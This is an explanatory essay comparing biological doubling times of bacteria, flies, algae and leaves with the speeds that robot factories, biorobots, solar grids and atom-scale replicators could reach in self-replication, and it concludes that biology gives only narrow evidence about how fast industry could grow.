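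Lynch and colleagues calculate a more cautious limit. To include helper proteins, they double the protein per ribosome to 15,000 amino acids, and they assume a ribosome adds an average of 12 amino acids a second. This gives a doubling time of about 21 minutes, or a growth rate of 50 per day. They call this an absolute upper bound, but *Vibrio natriegens* grows about twice as fast, at about 100 per day at 37 °C. The figure is more useful as a benchmark for their own data, which they adjusted to 20 °C.

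Cells with a nucleus, such as those of yeasts, algae and animals, have a lower maximum growth rate. Their ribosomes are about 1.5 times as large and need more helper proteins, so Lynch and colleagues put the maximum at 20 per day, a doubling time of 50 minutes. The smallest of these cells reach about half that rate. Yeast ribosomes are also slower, adding about ten amino acids a second according to *Central dogma rates and the trade-off between precision and economy*.

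### Body mass and growth rate

Biologists often describe the relation between size and growth by a power law,

g = c · M^b,

where g is the growth rate, M the body mass, and b an exponent that they estimate from data. If b is −0.25, an organism 10,000 times as heavy grows a tenth as fast.

Lynch and colleagues' data span almost 20 orders of magnitude in mass. The animal rates are the fastest at which an individual gains mass at any stage of life, usually when it is very young. Populations grow more slowly because animals take time to mature and breed. For single cells, individual and population growth rates are nearly the same. The table's last column gives the share of variation in growth rate within each group explained by differences in mass, with both on logarithmic scales.

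| Group | Exponent b | Variation explained by mass |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that eat organic food | +0.29 | 12% |
| Ciliates (single cells that swim with tiny hairs) | −0.23 | 41% |
| Crustaceans | −0.19 | 73% |
| Diatoms (single-celled algae) | −0.09 | 13% |
| Cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) | −0.03, not clearly different from zero | 1% |

Among bacteria that eat organic food, larger species grow faster. Among larger organisms that eat organic food, from amoebas to molluscs, growth rate scales as mass to the power b, with b about −0.2. An organism with ten times the mass grows 37% more slowly, and one with a million times the mass grows about 16 times more slowly. For organisms that live on sunlight, b is only about −0.07.

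Lynch and colleagues also drew an upper limit by eye for organisms with a nucleus that eat organic food. With M in micrograms of dry mass, it is

g = 3.1 · M^(−0.15) per day.

They write that a hundredfold increase in mass lowers this limit by about 30%, but their formula gives a 50% reduction for that increase and a 30% reduction for a tenfold one.

Two explanations for slower growth in larger organisms rely on physical limits. The first is that a larger cell has less surface for its volume, so if nutrients come in through the surface, b should be −1/3, or about −1/4 if large cells are flatter. The other is metabolic scaling theory, which *Biological scaling in green algae* summarises. Larger bodies distribute resources through branching networks such as blood vessels, and the geometry of these networks is supposed to make b −1/4.

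Both predict a steeper decline than the data show. Errors in measuring body mass could flatten the fitted lines, but Lynch and colleagues calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large. They suggest that chance in evolution also plays a part. Natural selection can remove a harmful mutation only if the harm exceeds roughly one divided by the effective population size, which is larger when chance has less effect on which genes spread. Larger species have smaller effective populations, so they accumulate more slightly harmful mutations, including some that slow growth.

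*E. coli* uses about 10 billion units of energy to build a cell, including about 100 for each useless letter of DNA. One such letter is therefore a disadvantage of one part in 100 million, which is just large enough for selection to act on in a bacterium with an effective population of 100 million. A yeast cell is about 100 times larger, so the disadvantage is 100 times smaller, and selection can't remove the letter.

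Simulations by Lynch and colleagues show that such mutations could slow growth gradually over a wide range of sizes. But they lack data on how much real mutations slow growth, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, large organisms grow more slowly than physics requires.

Bacteria need a different explanation because their exponent is positive. Some parts of a cell, such as ribosomes, DNA and the cell wall, can't shrink much, so they take up a larger share of the volume in very small cells.

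### Living on sunlight or minerals

Cyanobacteria, which make their own food from sunlight and carbon dioxide, grow almost ten times more slowly than bacteria that eat organic food. According to lines fitted by Lynch and colleagues, a bacterium with a dry mass of one picogram at 20 °C doubles in about 15 hours if it photosynthesises and about 1.6 hours if it eats organic food.

*E. coli* shows part of the reason. In rich broth it can absorb amino acids and other finished components. In Irwin and colleagues' defined medium it has to make more of them itself and takes three times as long to double. A photosynthetic cell starts from even simpler materials and must also build the proteins that capture light. *Systems and Photosystems* argues that crowding limits how much protein fits inside a cell, so protein used for other machinery leaves less room for ribosomes.

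The gap narrows in larger organisms because growth rate falls more slowly with size in those that photosynthesise. Some large plants grow faster than the upper limit Lynch and colleagues drew for animals and other heterotrophs. However, the measurements come from seedlings, which may be growing on food stored in the seed.

Bacteria that live on minerals in rock beneath the deep sea take around a year or more to double, at least 50,000 times as long as *Vibrio natriegens*, according to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025). The paper classes them as energy-limited, meaning that they spend most of their time collecting energy. In organisms that have plenty of energy, the speed of building molecules sets the doubling time instead.

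Ready-made food doesn't guarantee fast growth either. The bacterium that causes leprosy lives on its host's nutrients, but it takes 300 to 600 hours to double in the footpads of mice, according to figures cited by Gibson and colleagues.

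## Whether biological doubling times carry over to machines

A laboratory population of fruit flies doubles in about two and a half days, roughly 150 times as fast as an economy that doubles once a year. Flies are made of ordinary matter, so no law of physics prevents a complicated object from copying itself in days. Forecasts of robot factories that double in days or weeks rely on this fact. They also assume that machines able to run an economy could reproduce as quickly as organisms that eat ready-made food and build only more of themselves.

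### The case for treating biology as a guide

Evolution produced fast replicators without foresight, by keeping small changes that happened to help. Engineers can plan ahead and change many parts at once, so they might eventually build faster ones.

Forethought also argues that smaller machines could copy themselves faster, just as bacteria reproduce faster than large organisms. A smaller object has more surface for its volume, so it can take in more material for its mass. A cube a tenth as wide has ten times as much surface per kilogram, and could double ten times as fast if the flow of material through its surface were the only limit. Forethought therefore expects manufacturers to make machines smaller and smaller, ending with nanotechnology, in which atom-scale machines build larger things.

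An industry also has advantages over an animal. Its factories can specialise, as Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out, and its robots don't have to grow up. A fly takes about a week to grow from egg to adult even at 29 °C, whereas a robot can start work the day it leaves the factory, with a program copied from another robot in minutes. If fly populations can double in days despite these handicaps, well-designed machines might double even faster.

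### Why Forethought chose flies and rats

Bacteria reproduce much faster than any animal, but they may be too simple a model for a useful replicator, which has to be able to make all the machines of a modern economy, at least indirectly. The replicators might have instincts that make them stop multiplying under certain conditions and start building more complex machines, or they might take instructions from an AI. Forethought therefore looked for fast-breeding organisms with brains, which can act on what they sense. Fruit flies qualify, but they are weak and not very intelligent, so Forethought offers rats, with a doubling time of about six weeks, as a more cautious comparison.

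Neither flies nor rats could do the job Forethought has in mind. Forethought acknowledges that flies may be unable to follow arbitrary instructions, because nobody can program a fly's brain as they can a computer chip. Rats can learn tasks, but they can't operate a lathe. Only humans have built an industrial economy, and a human population takes 20 years to double when it grows at 3.5% a year, which is close to the fastest growth any large country has had.

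Robots need not take as long to reproduce as humans do, because much of a human generation goes into growing up and learning, and a robot can skip both. But no known organism reproduces as fast as a fly and can also build factories, so biology doesn't show that the combination is possible.

### Algae and ribosomes

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* uses a simpler organism, algae, to make a bolder argument. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. It describes algae as microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Many strains double in 10 to 20 hours, and a recently developed one takes just over two. Algae also contain ribosomes, which can make any protein given the right instructions. Proteins can then help make other materials, as when they guide calcium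 and phosphorus into the hard crystals of bone.

The supplement treats living things as a lower bound on what technology could achieve. Natural selection works slowly and through small changes, most of which have to be useful on their own. Even a mutation that improves reproduction by 3% takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution also builds mostly with proteins because a slightly altered protein often still works, but proteins rely on weak forces to keep their shape. Engineers can use steel and diamond instead. Aircraft already carry 10,000 times as much as the strongest birds, at more than ten times the speed.

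Such examples show that engineers can beat evolution at a single task, like carrying cargo. They are much weaker evidence about self-copying, because it takes a worldwide industry to make an aircraft, and nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials at any speed. Ribosomes can make all kinds of proteins, but only proteins. Organisms use those proteins to make bone, shell and wood, but not steel beams or computer chips.

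In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder rejects algae as the basis of an economy because they can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or move energy over long distances. An AI might get around this by using ribosomes to build better tools, as the supplement suggests, and then using them to work with stronger materials. But that would be a new technology, and the growth rate of algae is a poor guide to how fast it would work.

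### Raw materials and ready-made food

Organisms consist mainly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which they can take from air, water or food. Industry has to dig up rock, crush it and separate the metal from oxygen or sulphur. Miners process about 200 tons of rock for each ton of copper.

The energy needed per kilogram explains less of the difference in speed between organisms and machines than one might expect. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* reports that single-celled organisms short of energy grow by about a ten-thousandth of a gram per joule, so they need about 10 megajoules per kilogram. That is not far below Binder's estimate for steel.

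| Material | Energy used today (MJ per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Silicon for power switches | 66 | 8 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |

The comparison makes cells look slightly more efficient than they are, because the 10 megajoules exclude the energy stored in the food that becomes part of their bodies. The table also shows that better chemistry can't save industry much energy on its main metals. According to Binder, the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that.

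Most of the processing needn't take long either. Aluminium spends about a day in its molten bath, cast steel needs 18 hours to cool, and refining copper takes a week. A fast-growing economy could also avoid slow materials. Binder's solar grid uses ordinary silicon switches because silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly, though this makes the transformer core 2.7 times as heavy.

Computer chip production is harder to speed up. Even on Binder's optimistic assumption, an advanced chip takes 30 days to make, long enough for flies to double 12 times. An economy can double in less time than it takes to make a chip, just as bacteria can divide in less time than they take to copy their DNA. But to double as fast as flies, the economy would have to start about 4,000 chips for every one it was finishing.

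The fastest-growing organisms also avoid most of the biological equivalent of mining and smelting. A bacterium in rich broth absorbs finished amino acids, much as an assembly plant receives motors and chips from suppliers. Bacteria that have to make their own components, or live on sunlight, grow several times more slowly. A robot economy with no outside suppliers would resemble these slower bacteria.

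Bacteria in extreme environments can be far slower still. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* puts their doubling times at around a thousand years, almost eight orders of magnitude longer than those of the fastest bacteria. A solar-powered factory would have much more energy than these bacteria do, so their doubling times don't provide a forecast for factories either. But with a range this wide, an estimate based on biology depends almost entirely on which organism the forecaster chooses.

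### Copying the rest of the economy

A fly's offspring need only food and somewhere to live, but new robots need mines, power lines and chip plants. Suppose a population of replicators doubles in 2.5 days when it builds only more replicators, but every ton of replicators needs nine tons of other equipment. If that equipment takes as much work per ton to build as the replicators do and doesn't speed up production, the population and its equipment take 25 days to double.

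The real ratio could be much higher. Robot bodies make up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries. If fly-like machines had to do all the building and only 1.4% of their work went into copying themselves, doubling would take about six months. This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because mines and machine tools would do much of the work. But it shows that robots could reproduce as fast as flies while the economy grew far more slowly.

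### Whether large machines must be slower

In data from Lynch and colleagues, growth rate falls roughly as the 0.2 power of body mass among the larger organisms that eat organic food. The next table applies that rule to heavier bodies, starting with a one-milligram fruit fly that doubles in 2.5 days.

| Body | Mass | Doubling time from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 300 g | 4.5 weeks |
| Robot | 50 kg | 12 weeks |
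| NASA's lunar seed | 100 tons | 13 months |

The result for rats is reasonably close to Forethought's six weeks. The result for the lunar seed is close to the one year that NASA's team assumed, but this is a coincidence. With an exponent of 0.15 instead of 0.2, the seed would double in 16 weeks, and with 0.25 it would take almost four years.

The rule is weak evidence that large machines must copy themselves slowly. An animal grows from an egg and feeds all its tissues through blood vessels, while builders can assemble a factory from many sides at once. Harmful mutations may also be part of what slows large species, but engineers can correct such errors in a design. The rule does make bacteria and flies less useful as examples, because much of their speed may depend on being too small to do what a robot economy needs.

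### Robots grown from fly-like units

A reader of Forethought's note suggested a way to combine the speed of small organisms with the abilities of large ones. An AI would design the DNA of fly-like creatures that multiply on cheap feed. Large numbers of them would then merge into "biorobots" through something like metamorphosis. The biorobots would build ordinary mines, factories and power stations.

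The reader's example starts with 1,000 flies of one milligram each, which double every two days. Growing from their total mass of one gram to a billion tons, enough for 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms each, takes about 50 doublings, or 100 days. Metamorphosis would add days or weeks. The reader expected a workforce of this size one to two years after AI had automated research, even without a superintelligence.

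One of Forethought's researchers doubted that metamorphosis could do this, because it reorganises a single animal, and merging millions of animals into one working body would be a big jump. Larger and more sophisticated organisms also take longer to reproduce, and a designer might not be able to get around that pattern. It was also unclear how the creatures would adapt to the changing needs of an economy. Their DNA might not be able to hold all the necessary behaviour, and they might not be able to learn to take instructions from an AI.

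Another reader thought the proposal solved the wrong problem, because raw biomass is already easy to get and the difficult part is making one biorobot that works. The world's rice fields leave about a billion tons of straw a year, which would cost roughly $165 billion. A programmer can find and fix a software error within hours, but some faults in a living system appear only after weeks or months. Each round of testing would therefore last from the start of a biorobot's assembly until it did useful work, rather than the two days the flies take to double. Other organisms would also try to eat or infect the biorobots, and would evolve as they did so.

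The first reader replied that only cells with the designed DNA could assemble themselves into robots, so ordinary plant matter could not replace them. Disease should be manageable, since farmers keep cattle alive despite it. AI systems could use simulations to find most faults, and physical experiments mainly to correct the simulations. The reader thought this would take the equivalent of 100 to 200 years of human research, which AI could do much faster.

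The critic compared this to predicting American weather with a model trained only on British weather, which would still be unreliable after another century of work on the British data. The first reader answered that the biological simulations would be based on physics and chemistry as well as data. Neither had evidence about how accurate such simulations could become, and the proposal depends more on their accuracy than on how quickly flies breed.

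Feed would also limit growth sooner than the example suggests. If three-quarters of each body is water and no food goes to waste, the last doubling, to a billion tons, needs 125 million tons of dry feed in two days. That is more than six weeks of the world's rice straw production, and real animals waste most of what they eat. A large stockpile could support growth to that point, but the next doubling would need as much feed as all the earlier ones combined. Even a successful biorobot would replace only the robot's body, a small part of what the economy has to copy.

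### How quickly a solar collector can repay its energy

Another reader of the note objected that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels produce the energy needed to make more panels. If making a square metre of panel takes E joules and that square metre supplies P watts on average, the energy payback time is E / P seconds.

The objection is correct in principle, but new panels can help to power the production of the next ones, so the limit is again shorter by a factor of ln 2:

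shortest doubling time = ln 2 × E / P.

Today's silicon panels repay their energy in about a year, which gives a doubling time of eight months. Another reader replied that no physical law requires a year rather than a day or two, and pointed to duckweed, a floating plant that doubles within days.

A rough calculation for a leaf supports the reply. Suppose a square metre of leaf contains 50 grams of dry matter, which stores 17 megajoules per kilogram, and the leaf converts 2% of an average 200 watts of sunlight into new plant matter. Building the leaf takes 0.85 megajoules and it stores energy at 4 watts, so it repays its energy in two and a half days. The table compares the leaf with a present-day solar panel, whose building energy is calculated from its one-year payback time, and with the thin plastic film in Binder's solar grid.

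| Collector | Energy to build (MJ per m²) | Average power (watts per m²) | Payback time | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon panel | about 1,100 | 35 | 1 year | 8 months |
| Leaf | 0.85 | 4 | 2.5 days | 1.7 days |
| Binder's film | 4.1 | 40 | 1.2 days | 20 hours |

The film takes almost five times as much energy to build as the leaf but supplies ten times as much power, so the energy needed to build an artificial collector doesn't prevent it from matching a plant. But a leaf contains the machinery that makes more leaf, while the film produces only electricity, which must power separate mines, chemical plants and factories. Those facilities, along with cables and storage, lengthen the doubling time considerably.

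By the same formula, organisms that live on sunlight must be thin to grow quickly, because a layer twice as thick needs twice as much energy to build but receives the same sunlight. Bacteria in broth avoid this limit because their food contains energy that plants or other organisms collected earlier. If bacteria take 10 megajoules per kilogram to build, those that double in 9.8 minutes need about 12 kilowatts per kilogram. A film that supplied 40 watts per square metre could support only 3.4 grams of such bacteria per square metre.

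### Thermodynamic limits

In 2013 the MIT physicist Jeremy England derived a lower bound on the heat that a self-replicating system must release. Bionity's *How quickly can a bacterium grow?* reports that he applied it to *E. coli* and found that the bacterium replicates close to the thermodynamic limit of efficiency. The bound is

Q / kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g / δ),

where Q is the heat released in making a copy, kT is the typical thermal energy of a molecule at the surrounding temperature, and ΔS is the change in the system's internal entropy, or disorder, in units of k. The rate of copying is g, and δ is the rate at which a copy would spontaneously turn back into its raw materials. For a bacterium, δ is almost unimaginably small, so the minimum heat is large.

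*E. coli* could come close to this limit on heat and still be very far from any limit on speed. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of g, copying ten times as fast raises the minimum heat by only about 2.3 kT. That is tiny compared with the energy *E. coli* uses to build a cell, which is about 10 billion molecules of ATP at about 20 kT each. England's result shows that making durable copies must release heat, but it doesn't usefully limit the doubling time of a cell or a factory.

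The speed of their molecular machinery sets the practical limit on how fast bacteria can copy themselves. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* combines theory and measurement to estimate the shortest bacterial copying time at about 500 seconds. The fastest time for *Vibrio natriegens* is 588 seconds, about 20% longer. Measurements helped to produce the estimate, so this agreement isn't an independent test of it. The estimate also describes cells that use ribosomes, and a machine built in some other way could be faster or slower.

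Binder's limits are more relevant to industry because he starts with the materials a power system needs. The next table shows how fast his solar grid could double if factories required no energy and stood next to one another, allowing for the time materials spend in processing.

| Design | With today's energy per kg | At the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 2.3 days | 0.9 days |
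| Power used on site, with storage | 4.7 days | 1.9 days |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 9.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 8.7 days | 3.7 days |

Even perfect chemistry would shorten these times by a factor of only two to three. Part of the remaining delay comes from nightfall, since a solar field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. With factories included, doubling takes the 9 to 23 days given earlier. That is 10 to 26 times as fast as present silicon panels would allow, but still several times slower than fruit flies.

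### Machines on the scale of atoms

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects machines that place individual atoms to replicate much faster. It relies on Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), an analysis of such machines that, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, supports the idea of tiny factories that double every hour. The supplement also cites a calculation by Freitas that airborne replicators about a micrometre wide could block out the sky in less than three days. It adds that his assumptions err in opposite directions, so the true minimum could be anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

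Sunlight could power hourly doubling only if the machines formed a very thin layer. At 40 watts per square metre, a collector that has to double in an hour gets about 0.2 megajoules to build each new square metre. Turning carbon dioxide into solid carbon takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram, so each square metre could contain at most about six grams of carbon, which as diamond would be less than two micrometres thick. Replicators this thin could double hourly while they were sparse, but thicker ones would take longer, and once they covered the available surface, adding more would not collect more sunlight.

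Binder thinks nanotechnology would face the same constraints as his solar grid if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, because its batteries and cables would obey the same physics. He thinks such a system would still take weeks to double. If the machines could do everything locally, he can't rule out energy production doubling in several days. His estimate is slower than Drexler's because it concerns an economy's energy supply, while an isolated replicator may need nothing beyond its own body.

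Nobody has built the kind of general-purpose machine Drexler described. The supplement's best guess is that a superintelligence could design one, on the grounds that the problem mostly requires thinking and the experiments would be fairly quick. This is a judgement about future research, and how fast algae or bacteria multiply is not evidence for it.

### An existence proof with a narrow scope

Forethought calls days or weeks a reasonable "upper bound on how fast robot doublings could become". One reader objected that biology should provide a lower bound on the possible speed, since nobody would treat a cheetah as the fastest possible vehicle. The reader is right that the doubling times of flies can't establish a maximum. Natural selection favours organisms that leave surviving descendants, which often requires defences, stored food or long dormancy at the expense of fast growth.

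Flies can reproduce in days if they have food, even though they have bodies and brains, and algae cells can copy themselves in hours from sunlight and simple chemicals. These examples show that fast self-copying is possible and that physics doesn't require every complex replicator to take years. But neither organism makes the equipment that an industrial economy needs. Their doubling times don't guarantee a minimum speed for a robot economy or provide a forecast for robot factories, because they aren't evidence of when engineers could design comparable machines or how quickly those machines could copy the industries around them.
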